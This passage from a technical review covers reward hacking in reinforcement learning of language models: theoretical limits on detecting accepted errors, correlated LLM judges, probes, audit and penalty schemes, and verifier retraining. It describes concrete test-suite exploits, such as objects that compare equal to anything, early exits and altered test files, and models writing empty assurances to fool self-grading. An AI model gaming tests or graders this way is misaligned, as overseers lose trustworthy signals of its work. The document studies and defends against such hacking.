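The hacked share grows when the ratio of accepted errors to correct responses grows. The logarithm of that ratio changes at the rate (s_H − s_G) · g, which is:

$$p(1-p)\,\Big[\underbrace{(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N)}_{\text{leakage}} + \underbrace{q\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2}_{\text{hack bias}}\Big]$$

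Hack bias is never negative, and it increases with the hacked share. Accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to how often they appear, so the more of them a policy produces, the more strongly the update pushes it to produce more.

Leakage is positive when learning to be correct also teaches the hack. Suppose correct answers are more detailed than rejected ones, and padded wrong answers are more detailed still. Learning to add detail moves the policy from rejected answers to correct ones, and then to padded ones. If learning to be correct instead moves the policy away from the hack, leakage is negative and works against hack bias.

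In the simplest case, a prompt has one response of each type and the policy can adjust each one's score separately. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows only if accepted errors already outnumber correct responses. Language models use the same weights for every response, so this threshold can be much lower or higher.

Moya and colleagues tested the formula in a simulation with eight prompts and 48 possible responses to each, where they could calculate every gradient exactly. The verifier accepted two-thirds of responses at the start. These are the starting values and the results:

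| Hacked share | Leakage | Hack bias | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | Rose |
| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 50% | −1 | 2.0 | Fell throughout |
| 30% | +1 | 1.2 | Rose briefly, then fell |
| 30% | −3 | 1.2 | Rose |

The last two runs differ from the second only in the features of the rejected responses. Even responses that earn no reward can therefore determine whether hacking takes over, because they affect which direction raises acceptance.

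Correctness can rise at first even as the hacked share grows. In the second run, rising acceptance initially added about 0.035 to the probability of a correct response per unit of training time, while the shift towards accepted errors removed only 0.006. In the third run, the corresponding figures were 0.031 and 0.037, so correctness fell from the start, even though the reward rose as it had in the second run.

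### One training record, several possible truths

Suppose a user asks for a program that decides whether a year is a leap year, and the tests cover only 1901 to 2099. Program A accepts every year divisible by 4. Program B does the same but rejects years divisible by 100 and not by 400, such as 1900. Both pass every test. B is right if the user wants the modern Gregorian calendar, and A is right if the user is a historian who wants the older Julian one. If the user only enters years in the tested range, both are right.

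The policy writes A 50% of the time, B 30% of the time, and a program that fails the tests otherwise. Someone then proposes to move ten percentage points from A to B:

| What the user needs | Correct now | Accepted errors now | Correct after the change | Accepted errors after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gregorian calendar | 30% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Julian calendar | 50% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
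| Tested years only | 80% | 0% | 80% | 0% |

Training looks the same in all three cases. Each run starts from the same model, and with the same random choices that model writes the same program, gets the same verdict and receives the same update, so the next step also starts from identical models. The training record is therefore the same in every case, even if it includes the policy's weights, probabilities and gradients at every step. Moya and colleagues derive three limits from this.

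The first concerns detecting that accepted errors exist. An alarm based only on the training record must go off equally often for the Gregorian user, whose policy produces many errors, and for the user who needs only the tested years, whose policy produces none. Its detection rate therefore equals its false-alarm rate.

Even a developer who knows that some errors exist has no guaranteed way to identify them. If a monitor calls B correct with probability r, it is wrong with probability 1 − r for the Gregorian user and r for the Julian one. These probabilities add up to 1, so the monitor is wrong at least half the time for at least one of the users.

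The most important limit for training is on what the paper calls selective control, which means making accepted errors less likely without making correct responses less likely. For the Gregorian user, this requires making program A less likely without making program B less likely. For the Julian user, it requires the reverse, so no update can achieve selective control for both. A developer could make both programs less likely, but that would also make the correct response less likely for each user.

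The same argument applies to penalties that use no information about correctness. Moya and colleagues ran their simulation with a gradient penalty and evaluated it under two opposite labellings of the accepted responses. Without the penalty, training achieved selective control at every recorded moment under the first labelling and never under the second. With a strong penalty, it never did so under the first and did so less than a quarter of the time under the second. No penalty setting achieved selective control under both labellings at the same moment.

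A KL penalty provides a weaker guarantee. If the policy is K nats from its reference, the probability of an accepted error can differ from the reference's by at most √(K/2). This bound is ten percentage points at 0.02 nats, but it has no effect at 2 nats or more. The penalty also doesn't determine whether errors become more or less likely. If training has made the policy more accurate than its reference, pulling it back can increase errors.

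### What the limits assume

The proofs show that no method works for every labelling in which rejected responses are wrong, including absurd labellings, but a method could still work on a particular task. Someone reading the output of a policy that answers 0 to every mathematics problem would recognise the failure at once, but only by using knowledge of mathematics that the verifier's record doesn't contain.

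The verifier also stays fixed. A new test for the year 1900 would distinguish the two programs, but whoever writes it has to know which calendar the user wants in order to set the right answer.

Assuming that the verifier accepts every correct response makes the problem easier. If it can also reject correct responses, even more labellings fit the same record, so the limits still hold. Success also becomes harder to measure, because total correctness could fall even if the verifier accepts fewer errors and its acceptance rate stays the same. This could happen if the policy stops writing correct responses that the verifier rejects.

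The growth formula requires stronger assumptions than the limits do. It describes exact, continuous training at one moment, so a positive rate doesn't mean that hacking will keep growing. The limits apply to any training method that uses only the verifier's feedback.

### Adding other verifiers

A developer can escape the limits by assuming something about how verifiers make mistakes. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, studied classifiers whose mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed. If acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, and a fraction c of responses is correct, the covariance between the verdicts of verifiers i and j is:

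$$4c(1-c)\,J_i J_j$$

Suppose half of the responses are correct and three verifiers' verdicts have pairwise covariances of 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. The first verifier's J² is then 0.48 × 0.40/0.30, or 0.64, and the three J values are either 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 or −0.8, −0.6 and −0.5. The covariances don't determine the sign, because swapping all the true labels reverses every J and leaves the covariances unchanged. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, extended the method to estimate c as well, but still had to assume that most of the classifiers are better than random.

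Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. If all the verifiers reward the same wrong quality, such as length, but otherwise make independent mistakes, their covariances have the same form as if they tracked correctness. The calculation then measures how well each verifier detects that quality. Parisi and colleagues show that a group of classifiers with its own target can be detected when the others track correctness, but there is no such contrast when all of them share the bias.

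*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the truth. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. People disagree about many of these items, so some of the shared errors may be defensible answers. But a test on choosing the better of two responses also gave about two effective votes.

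*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models used as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge tends to accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. The paper recommends calibrating every pairing of model and judge against ground truth.

Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, points out that if two judges grade the same answer differently, at least one must be wrong. An alarm based on this logic gives no false positives, provided the question has a right answer. But it can't identify which judge is wrong, and it doesn't go off when both make the same mistake.

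When two verifiers disagree about a response, the further assumption that both accept every correct response can settle which one is wrong. The response must then be incorrect, so the verifier that accepted it made the error. Zhang's audit of leaky code tests relied on this assumption, but the larger test suite turned out to reject some correct programs.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to use people's known error rates to correct for mistakes in the human labels used to calibrate a judge. Suppose people approve 90% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones, and they approve 380 of 500 responses that a judge accepted. If x of the 500 are correct, then 0.9x + 0.2(500 − x) = 380, so x = 400 and the judge accepted 100 wrong responses. Treating the human labels as the truth would have put that number at 120.

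The correction assumes that people's mistakes are independent of the judge's. If the policy learns to write wrong responses that fool both, people might approve 60 of those 100 errors instead of 20. The same calculation then gives an estimate of only 43 errors. It also doesn't identify which responses are wrong, and someone must first measure the human error rates against the truth.

### Probes that forecast hacking

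Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for early signs of hacking in the policy itself. They trained models on competition programming problems with an incomplete test suite. A program could cheat the suite by returning an object that compares equal to anything, exiting before the tests finished, or adding a file that changed how the tests ran. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on this suite and less than 10% on the complete one. In the main 14-billion-parameter model, the training score reached 0.86, while the true score peaked at 0.49 and fell to 0.12.

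At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of hacks and asked whether each solved the task, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could pass while being wrong. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers from 0 to 5. The probe score was the share of hacks for which all three answers got at least 4.

The probe score passed 0.35 about 40 steps before the hack rate settled above 25%. It also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hack rate could predict. Checkpoints that had a high probe score but hacked less than 5% of the time averaged a 37% hack rate 20 steps later, while those that had a low probe score but already hacked 15% to 30% of the time averaged only 25%.

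This only seems to contradict the limits. The probe reads just the policy, whose weights are part of the training record, but it depends on truth from several other sources. The researchers used the complete test suite to decide which programs belonged in the set of hacks and to measure the hack rates that made the 0.35 threshold meaningful. They also knew the three exploits in advance. The grades relied on the two grading models' existing knowledge of programming, and people checked 600 of them.

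The policy also has knowledge from its earlier training on human writing. The limits compare possible truths while holding the starting model fixed, but a real model's beliefs are evidence about which truth is more likely. Still, a developer can't assume that those beliefs are accurate. At step 40, the model's reasoning justified 82% of the fixed hacks as correct solutions. By step 200, it justified only 14% and identified 74% as wrong.

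The probe score is a better measure of whether a policy can recognise an exploit than of whether it is currently using one. When Beigi and colleagues switched a hacking model to the complete tests, its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the probe score stayed near 0.73, so an alarm set at 0.35 would have kept sounding. The high score still reflected a remaining risk, because when the flawed tests returned, the hack rate reached 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

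The researchers also fitted a probe that predicted the grades from the model's internal activations, even for types of exploit left out of the fitting. The probe may therefore also detect unfamiliar hacks, but all the exploits came from one programming environment. A developer using the probe elsewhere needs some true outcomes to check that a high score still predicts hacking.

### Feedback from outside the corrupted channel

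*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved a similar result for agents in general. In one of its examples, a household robot's reward sensor malfunctions in the shower and reports the maximum reward. Without further information, the robot can't tell whether the shower is worthless or whether the shower reward is real and the reward for baking cakes is false.

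For any true reward r between 0 and 1, the proof also constructs another world where the true reward is 1 − r and a sensor fault produces the same observations. A plan that earns a total of 70 over 100 steps in the first world earns 30 in the second. If every kind of fault is possible, no strategy can reduce its worst-case loss, relative to the best plan, below half the maximum. Even when at most two situations have false rewards, an agent that tries to infer the true rewards can do almost as badly as possible.

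Everitt and colleagues found that choosing at random among situations with high observed rewards gives some protection. If at most 0.1% of situations are corrupt and high true rewards are common, the method guarantees an average loss of at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee requires real high rewards to far outnumber false ones. A policy with a large hacked share doesn't meet that condition, because many of its highest-scoring responses are accepted errors.

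Richer feedback can solve the problem completely. The robot could leave the shower and ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower was useful. If at most k situations give false information, the agent can learn every true reward as long as it can observe each one from a situation known to be safe or from more than 2k situations. In the second case, a majority vote always gives the right answer.

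The majority condition is hard to meet with language-model judges because a response that misleads one judge often misleads the others, whereas a faulty sensor in the shower doesn't affect what the robot hears in the kitchen. On the 51 items where all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong, no vote among them could have produced the correct verdict. Ensembles have the same problem, and debate depends on a critic that has information the judge lacks. A trusted check of an individual response is closer to the safe situation in the theorem. Moya and colleagues base their correction on such audits.

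## How many true labels keep training on target

No fixed share of true labels keeps training on target. In one experiment 1% was nearly enough, and in another a third was far too little until the researchers changed which responses they checked. The share needed depends on how much each label changes the reward, which responses are labelled, which kinds of error the labels can catch, and how often the policy is already hacking the reward when the checks begin.

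Four recent studies used labels in different ways. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, had a policy grade its own answers and showed it the true answer while it graded some of them. Moya and colleagues audited some accepted responses and used the errors they found to correct the training update. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, turned the reward for each hack they caught into a penalty. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained on majority votes and replaced some of them with true answers.

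| Task and study | Model | Share labelled | What a label does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (Rentschler and Roberts) | Qwen3-4B | None | – | Accuracy collapses late |
| | | 1% of problems | Shows the grader the true answer | Slight loss of accuracy |
| | | 10% of problems | Same | Accuracy stays stable |
| Replacing digits (Moya and colleagues) | Qwen2-0.5B | None | – | 2.2% correct |
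| | | 25% of accepted responses | Pushes the policy away from caught errors | 95.2% correct |
| LeetCode programming (Li and colleagues) | Qwen3-4B | None | – | 53% hacks |
| | | 33% of accepted responses, at random | Penalises a caught hack | 36–56% hacks |
| | | 33%, groups with fewest passes first | Same | 0–0.2% hacks |
| | | 10%, groups with fewest passes first | Same | 40–45% hacks |
| Competition mathematics (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | None | – | 36.5% correct |
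| | | 20% of problems, at random | Replaces the majority vote | 35.5% correct |
| | | 20%, chosen by predicted value | Same | 43.6% correct |
| | | All | Same | 44.6% correct |

The shares of true labels aren't directly comparable across studies, because the true answer to a mathematics problem can be used to check every response to it, while an audit of a program checks only that program. Two of the studies also calculate the share from accepted responses only. With the fewest-passes rule at 33%, Li and colleagues used about 1,350 audits for 10,240 responses, or 13% of all responses. At 25%, Moya and colleagues used 72 audits for 320 responses, or 23%.

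### What a hack earns under random audits

Suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0. An audit catches each hack with probability ρ and changes its reward to −c. On average, a hack then earns:

$$(1-\rho) - \rho c = 1 - \rho(1+c)$$

Hacking has a lower expected reward than failing only if c, the penalty for a caught hack, is greater than (1 − ρ)/ρ, where ρ is the audit rate. With c = 1, the audit rate has to be above 50%. If developers audit a third of responses, the penalty must exceed 2, and at audit rates of 25%, 10% and 1% it must exceed 3, 9 and 99. If a caught hack gets 0, like any other failure, hacking has a higher expected reward than failing at every audit rate below 100%.

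On problems the policy can't solve, hacking should be compared with failing. More generally, if an honest attempt succeeds with probability s, its average reward is s, and hacking earns less on average once the audit rate ρ is high enough that ρ(1 + c) exceeds 1 − s. With c = 1, the audit rate must exceed 50% on an impossible problem, 20% on one the policy solves 60% of the time, and 5% on one it solves 90% of the time. Easier problems need a lower audit rate because a hack adds less to the reward the policy would earn honestly.

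Li and colleagues tested random audits on LeetCode problems. A program could interfere with the initial check, but not with the full test suite used for the audit. A pass earned 3.5, a failure 0.5 and a caught hack −2.5. A caught hack was therefore as far below a failure as a pass was above it, which is equivalent to c = 1. With a third of accepted responses audited, a hack still earned 1 point more than a failure on average, compared with 3 points more for a pass.

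Hacking persisted with or without random audits. About a quarter of responses were hacks at the start. Over the last ten of 40 steps, the share was 53% without audits, 46–56% when the researchers audited single responses at random, and 36–52% when they audited whole groups at random.

A heavier penalty doesn't always help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a group contains only hacks and failures and the audit catches every hack, the hacks get the same advantage whatever the size of the penalty. Li and colleagues also tried c = 4 while auditing 40% of groups at random. By the arithmetic above, a hack should have earned −1 on average, yet hacking persisted in both runs. The division can explain this if it reduces the effective penalty to about 1, because the 40% audit rate is then below the 50% threshold.

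### Why 1% was nearly enough for a self-grading policy

If 1% of answers are audited, a hack earns less reward on average than an honest answer only if a caught hack loses more than 99 times what an uncaught one gains. Rentschler and Roberts nevertheless found that true answers to 1% of problems prevented a collapse.

In one experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on GSM8K's school-level maths problems. After each solution, the same model was asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the accuracy reached by training on true answers. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply, because the model had learned to repeat its answer and write empty assurances that it was the only logical one.

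In one example, a customer had ordered $15 of food and needed to reach $18 for free delivery. The policy answered 12 before doing any working, then justified it by writing 18 − 18 + 12 = 12.

Averaging scores from the policy and three frozen models from other developers made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse. Rentschler and Roberts then put the true answer in the grading prompt for some problems. The policy didn't see the answer while writing its solution, so it couldn't behave differently on those problems. Accuracy stayed stable with answers to 10% of problems and declined only slightly with answers to 1%.

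The form of the reward may explain why so few true answers were enough. The reward is the logarithm of a probability, which can't rise above 0 but has no lower limit. Suppose the grader gives "Yes" a probability of 90% after a correct solution and 99% after a hack. An uncaught hack then gains only 0.095. If the grader has the true answer and gives "Yes" a probability of one in 100,000, the hack loses 11.5, about 120 times as much, so providing the true answer 1% of the time is enough. If the reward were the probability itself, the hack would gain 0.09 and could lose at most 1, so the grader would need the true answer more than about 8% of the time.

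This explanation also depends on two conditions. First, the grader must give "Yes" a very low probability once it sees the answer. If that probability were still one in 1,000, the loss would be only 72 times the gain, and a 1% rate of true labels wouldn't be enough. Second, the calculation of advantages must preserve the large loss. Rentschler and Roberts subtracted the group's average reward but didn't divide by the standard deviation. If they had, a single hack in a group of six otherwise equal responses would have an advantage of +2.2 when uncaught and −2.2 when caught, however large the loss, and the rate of true labels would have to be above 50%.

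Li and colleagues ran a comparison that supports this part of the explanation. Their second task, Countdown-Code, asks for a program that combines given numbers to reach a target, and the policy could cheat by altering the puzzle. A pass earned 1.2 and a failure 0.2. They audited a random 28% of accepted responses and gave each caught hack −5.94. Accepted hacks, caught or not, therefore averaged −0.8, the same reward they would get if every accepted response were audited and each hack given −0.8. Hacks made up 0.8% of responses late in training without GRPO's rescaling and 19% with it. These are single runs, but they show that a large, occasional penalty is much less effective when GRPO rescales it.

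Nobody has run the 1% experiment with a bounded reward, so the explanation remains an inference. Rentschler and Roberts suggest instead that the true answers keep the grader's judgements of correctness tied to the truth. But their loss covers only the words of the solution, so a revealed answer could train the grader only indirectly, through the weights it shares with the policy.

The 1% figure may also depend on how easy the problems were. When the grader can see the true answer, an honest mistake scores as badly as a hack, so the label helps only if the six attempts at a problem include a correct one to reinforce. A policy that solves 90% of problems will nearly always get at least one of the six right.

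### Reversing the reward where hacks gain most

Li and colleagues call their penalty "reflected" because it is as far below the reward for a failure as the reward for a pass is above it. If a pass earns *a* and a failure earns *b*, a caught hack gets 2*b* − *a*. In the LeetCode experiment, a pass earns 3.5 and a failure earns 0.5, so a caught hack gets −2.5.

Suppose a group contains four hacks and 12 failures. Before an audit, the average reward is 1.25, so each hack is 2.25 above the average and each failure is 0.75 below it. If an audit gives the hacks the same reward as failures, all 16 rewards are equal and the group contributes nothing to training. With the reflected penalty, the average becomes −0.25, so each hack is 2.25 below it and each failure is 0.75 above it, which exactly reverses the group's effect on training. In groups that also contain correct responses, the reversal isn't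 exact, but caught hacks still have the lowest reward.

The difference matters even if every accepted response gets an audit. When Li and colleagues gave caught hacks the same reward as failures, 1.4%, 8.4% and 21.1% of late responses in three runs were still hacks, compared with none under the reflected penalty. Some programs contained the exploit but also solved the problem correctly, so they passed the audit and earned the full reward, which helped the exploit persist. In the worst run, 43% of late responses contained an attempt at it.

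With a smaller budget, the choice of which groups to audit also matters. If k of the 16 responses in a group pass, GRPO gives each passing response an advantage of √((16 − k)/k). A hack has an advantage of 3.9 if it is the only pass, 1.7 if it is among four passes, and 0.6 if it is among 12. Catching a hack that is the only pass therefore removes more than six times as much unwanted reinforcement as catching one among 12 passes.

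Li and colleagues audited whole groups, starting with those that had the fewest passes, until they had checked a third of all passes. These groups contained a higher proportion of hacks. In the first five steps, 55–63% of audits found a hack, compared with 44–46% when they audited groups in random order.

Hacking almost disappeared within about ten steps in all three runs. On new problems, at most 0.3% of responses were hacks, compared with 49–62% after random group audits. The method also used about half as many labels, partly because the budget is a share of passes and there are fewer passes once the hacks are gone.

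Choosing which groups to audit doesn't reduce hacking without the reflected penalty. In one pair of runs, the researchers audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step. When caught hacks received the failure reward, 46% of responses late in training were hacks, about as many as when the researchers chose the eight groups at random. When caught hacks received the reflected penalty instead, 0.04% of late responses were hacks.

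A budget of 20% of passes also suppressed hacking, but 10% didn't. Raising the penalty from −2.5 to −11.5 at the 10% budget helped only temporarily, as one would expect from the division by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues then multiplied the change in each audited group's advantages by 3.1 after the division. This reduced hacking to 0.04% at the 10% budget, using a third of the labels that the original 33% budget needed.

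Large corrections from few audits can still lower accuracy. On Countdown-Code, Li and colleagues audited groups at random and scaled up each correction so that the average update matched a full audit's. Hacking fell to between 0.4% and 2.2% of responses, but accuracy on new puzzles was 8 to 12 points lower than with the fewest-passes rule. Accuracy with a full audit was within about two points of that rule's. Because the random method had the same average update as a full audit, its lower accuracy must come from noise around that average and from how it distributed the audits. In one run, keeping the scaled corrections but choosing groups by their number of passes recovered most of the lost accuracy.

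Suppressing hacks doesn't necessarily produce more correct answers. On LeetCode, accuracy was about the same whether hacking disappeared or spread, probably because most hacks were on problems the model would otherwise have failed. In a single run on Countdown-Code, accuracy on new puzzles was 5.3 points higher with the fewest-passes rule than with random group audits.

A developer can estimate in advance whether a budget will be enough. Li and colleagues took about 1,000 prompts and added up the advantages that the starting policy's hacks would have after the planned audits. A negative total predicted that training would suppress hacking. The prediction was right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 where they had recorded it beforehand.

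But the estimate also requires true labels. In a related calculation on Countdown-Code, a set of 1,000 groups had 5,250 passes to check, well over three times as many as the fewest-passes rule used during training. In a long training run, such a set could still save more labels than it uses.

### Choosing which answers to buy

When the reward is a majority vote, a true answer is most useful if the vote is wrong and some responses are right. Wang and colleagues measure this by calculating the advantages under the vote and under the true answer, then taking the distance between the two lists:

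$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\sum_i (A_i^{\text{true}} - A_i^{\text{vote}})^2}$$

Suppose four responses answer 12, 12, 12 and 7. If 7 is right, the true answer reverses every advantage and the gap is 4. If the right answer is 9, which none of the responses gave, the true advantages are all zero and the gap is 2. If 12 is right, the gap is 0, so obtaining the true answer would change nothing.

Since nobody can calculate the gap before buying the answer, Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers to predict it from the spread of the answers, the lengths of the responses and the policy's internal activations. The first predicts which votes are reliable, and training keeps those. The second estimates the gap for the remaining problems. The developer buys answers where the estimate is largest and discards the other doubtful votes. Each bought answer also becomes a new training example for the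 classifiers.

The researchers trained three Qwen3 models on DAPO, the mathematics set on which majority voting had collapsed in earlier experiments. These are average scores on six test sets:

| Labels used in training | 1.7B, % | 4B, % | 8B, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True answers to a random 20%, votes on the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| True answers to the 20% with the largest actual gap, votes on the rest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
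| True answers to 20% by predicted gap, doubtful votes discarded | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True answers to everything | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Labelling problems at random was no better than using no true answers, and training still collapsed. Random labelling may have reversed too few of the wrong updates. On problems like the first example, where a true answer reverses every advantage, labelling 20% at random leaves 60% of the net push in the wrong direction on average. Reversing that push would require labelling more than half.

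Much of the improvement came from discarding bad votes. Even choosing problems by the actual gap, which requires knowing all the answers, did worse when the votes on the remaining problems stayed in training. Wang and colleagues also found that training only on a random 20% of problems, with true answers, worked better than adding votes on the other 80%.

With 20% of the answers, the full method closed 88% of the score gap between majority votes and complete labelling for the largest model, but only 55% for the mid-sized one. The smallest model matched complete labelling with 40% of the answers. Wang and colleagues defined the goal as maximising the score of the best checkpoint in a run, and a developer would need more true answers to find that checkpoint.

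Knowing the labels in advance would also save many audits of programs. When Li and colleagues chose groups by their actual gap on Countdown-Code, they suppressed hacking with 648 labels, compared with 1,403 for the fewest-passes rule. No real developer could know the labels in advance, but the result suggests that better predictions could roughly halve the number needed.

### Correcting the update instead of the reward

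Moya and colleagues leave the verifier's reward unchanged and add a correction to the training update. Let g be the gradient of the acceptance rate and h the gradient of the probability of an accepted error. Moving directly against h makes these errors rarer, but can also make correct responses rarer because both depend on the same weights. The projected audit correction therefore removes the part of h that points along g:

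$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\|g\|^2}\, g\right)$$

Here λ sets the correction's strength. Suppose the policy has two weights. Raising the first by one unit raises the probabilities of correct responses and accepted errors by 2 points each. Raising the second by one unit lowers the probability of correct responses by 1 point and raises that of accepted errors by 1. Then g is (4, 0) and h is (2, 1). For each unit of strength, moving directly against h lowers accepted errors by 5 points but also lowers correct responses by 3. The projected correction changes only the second weight, so it lowers accepted errors by 1 point and raises correct responses by 1.

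The ordinary update still pushes towards accepted errors. In the example, it moves the first weight by 4 units, which raises both probabilities by 8 points. Errors become rarer only if the correction's strength is above 8.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on a task in which the model replaces six digits with pairs of digits according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt included a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so the verifier accepted a wrong answer whenever the model copied the hint. At the start, 30.5% of the model's responses were correct. After 20 rounds of plain GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct.

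With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted response, 93.9% when they audited half, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. These are averages of five runs, and the differences are within the variation between runs. Auditing a quarter took 72 audits per run instead of 293. At that rate, each caught error counted four times to make up for the errors the audits missed. The researchers also made every correction at least as large as the ordinary update, so having fewer audits made the correction's direction less accurate but didn't make the correction weaker.

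Removing the part of h along g mattered less than the theory might suggest. When all accepted responses were audited, the projected correction led the plain one 85.0% to 65.6% after five rounds. By the end, the plain correction was slightly ahead at all three audit rates.

The method did badly in another setting, Countdown-Code, where the original version ruined the policy in a single step. Li and colleagues adapted it, but 65% of late responses were hacks, compared with 15% without the projection. They point out that the unchanged reward keeps reinforcing hacks at every step, so the correction has to outweigh it. They ran each version only once, but the good result on the digit task doesn't carry over automatically.

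The theorem behind the correction also has a coverage condition. If the set of audited responses is fixed, it must include every accepted error the policy might produce. Random audits need only a weaker condition, that every accepted response has a known, nonzero chance of being audited and each caught error is weighted by the inverse of that chance. Auditing a random quarter of all accepted responses satisfies this condition, but auditing every English response and no others doesn't, even if English makes up 90% of the output, because training could shift the policy's errors into another language.

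Moya and colleagues tested incomplete coverage in simulations by always auditing the same fraction of the possible responses. Accepted errors remained common when that fraction was small but became rarer as it grew, nearly disappearing in a simulation with a small neural network. Incomplete coverage can work if learning to avoid the audited errors also makes the unaudited ones less likely.

The fewest-passes rule depends on the same kind of generalisation, because it seldom audits groups in which most responses pass. It worked when the policy stopped hacking before hacks filled those groups. In the LeetCode runs that gave caught hacks only the failure reward, the share of all hacks that were in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%. The groups with the fewest passes then contained no more hacks than groups chosen at random.

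### Rare hacks and late starts

Detecting hacking requires a number of audits, not a share of responses. If a fraction q of accepted responses are hacks, the chance that n random audits find none is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a hacked share of 1%, this falls to 5% at:

$$n = \frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.99} \approx 298$$

If 1% of outputs are hacked, it takes about 300 audits to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 10% it takes only 29, and at 0.1% about 3,000. The same numbers apply to each kind of hack, so a sample large enough to detect hacking in general can easily miss a rare type.

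In a run as long as R1-Zero's 10,400 steps, auditing 300 responses every 100 steps would take roughly 31,000 audits, or 0.6% of responses. But 100 steps may be too long to wait between checks. In the LeetCode run with the heavier penalty and a 10% budget, hacking rose from 2% of responses to 45% in about 30 steps, which included a restart of the optimiser. Checking every ten steps would take ten times as many audits, or about 6% of responses.

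Auditing the same share of passes can be inadequate if it starts late. With 20% of passes audited and the fewest-passes rule, Li and colleagues reduced hacking to at most 0.3% when they began from step 80 of an unaudited run. In a single run that began from step 120, 31% of late responses were hacks. They don't report how common hacks were at step 120, but the policy had by then trained for another 40 steps with nothing to discourage hacking.

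None of these experiments trained a model with more than 8 billion parameters. The programming runs lasted 40 steps and the digit runs 20 rounds, too short to show whether hacking would return later. Li and colleagues also had an audit that was practical to run on every accepted response. Their tasks, like the mathematics and digit tasks, have answers a program can check, which makes the labels far more reliable than a person's judgement of a medical answer or an essay.

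## Retraining the verifier, and when the labels themselves are wrong

Developers can also improve the verifier by adding labelled responses to its training data, so that it scores similar responses more accurately. When the labels are right, this can greatly reduce over-optimisation, even if only a small share of responses is labelled. But the verifier also learns any mistakes in the labels and applies them to every response it scores.

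Most versions follow the same loop:

1. The current policy writes responses.
2. The developers select some of them, at random or by their scores.
3. People or an exact checker label the selected responses.
4. The developers refit the verifier on the new labels, usually together with the old ones.
5. The policy trains against the refitted verifier, and the loop starts again.

The responses used to retrain the verifier have to come from the current policy because old ones may not include the behaviour that training has made common. If one in 10,000 of the starting policy's responses is padded, a labelled set of 1,000 will probably contain no padded ones. Once the policy has learned to pad half of its responses, a labelled set of ten new ones will contain about five that are padded.

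### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the retraining loop for four rounds, using a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the source of true labels. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main proxy reward models had 70 million. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better response in each pair. The researchers then trained a new proxy on these choices and a policy against that proxy for 6,000 steps. They repeated most settings with eight random seeds.

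In the first round, gold reward collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its starting point and ended below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold reward at the same distances. The gap between proxy and gold rewards narrowed with each round, but the gains became small after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

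Training each proxy on the comparisons from every round so far gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the latest 1,000 comparisons, or a mixed sample of the same size, did less well but still prevented the collapse. The first proxy also had 1,000 comparisons, so this improvement came from labelling a later policy's responses rather than from having more labels. Keeping all the comparisons may have helped further only because it provided more data, since the fourth proxy then had 4,000 comparisons.

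Old cases can also show whether a refit has undone an earlier repair. *Reward Engine* (2026) describes a system that borrows this idea from software testing. The system accepts a repair to a reward only if the repaired version passes the past cases it has accumulated, and then keeps the reward fixed while it is in use.

Wolf and colleagues also tried combining proxies from different rounds, by averaging their scores, averaging their weights or taking the lowest score. With 70-million-parameter proxies, none of these matched keeping all the data, and averaging did about as well as using the newest proxy alone. A likely reason is that the older proxies still have the blind spots that the new labels fixed. With 160-million-parameter proxies, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score came close to keeping all the data.

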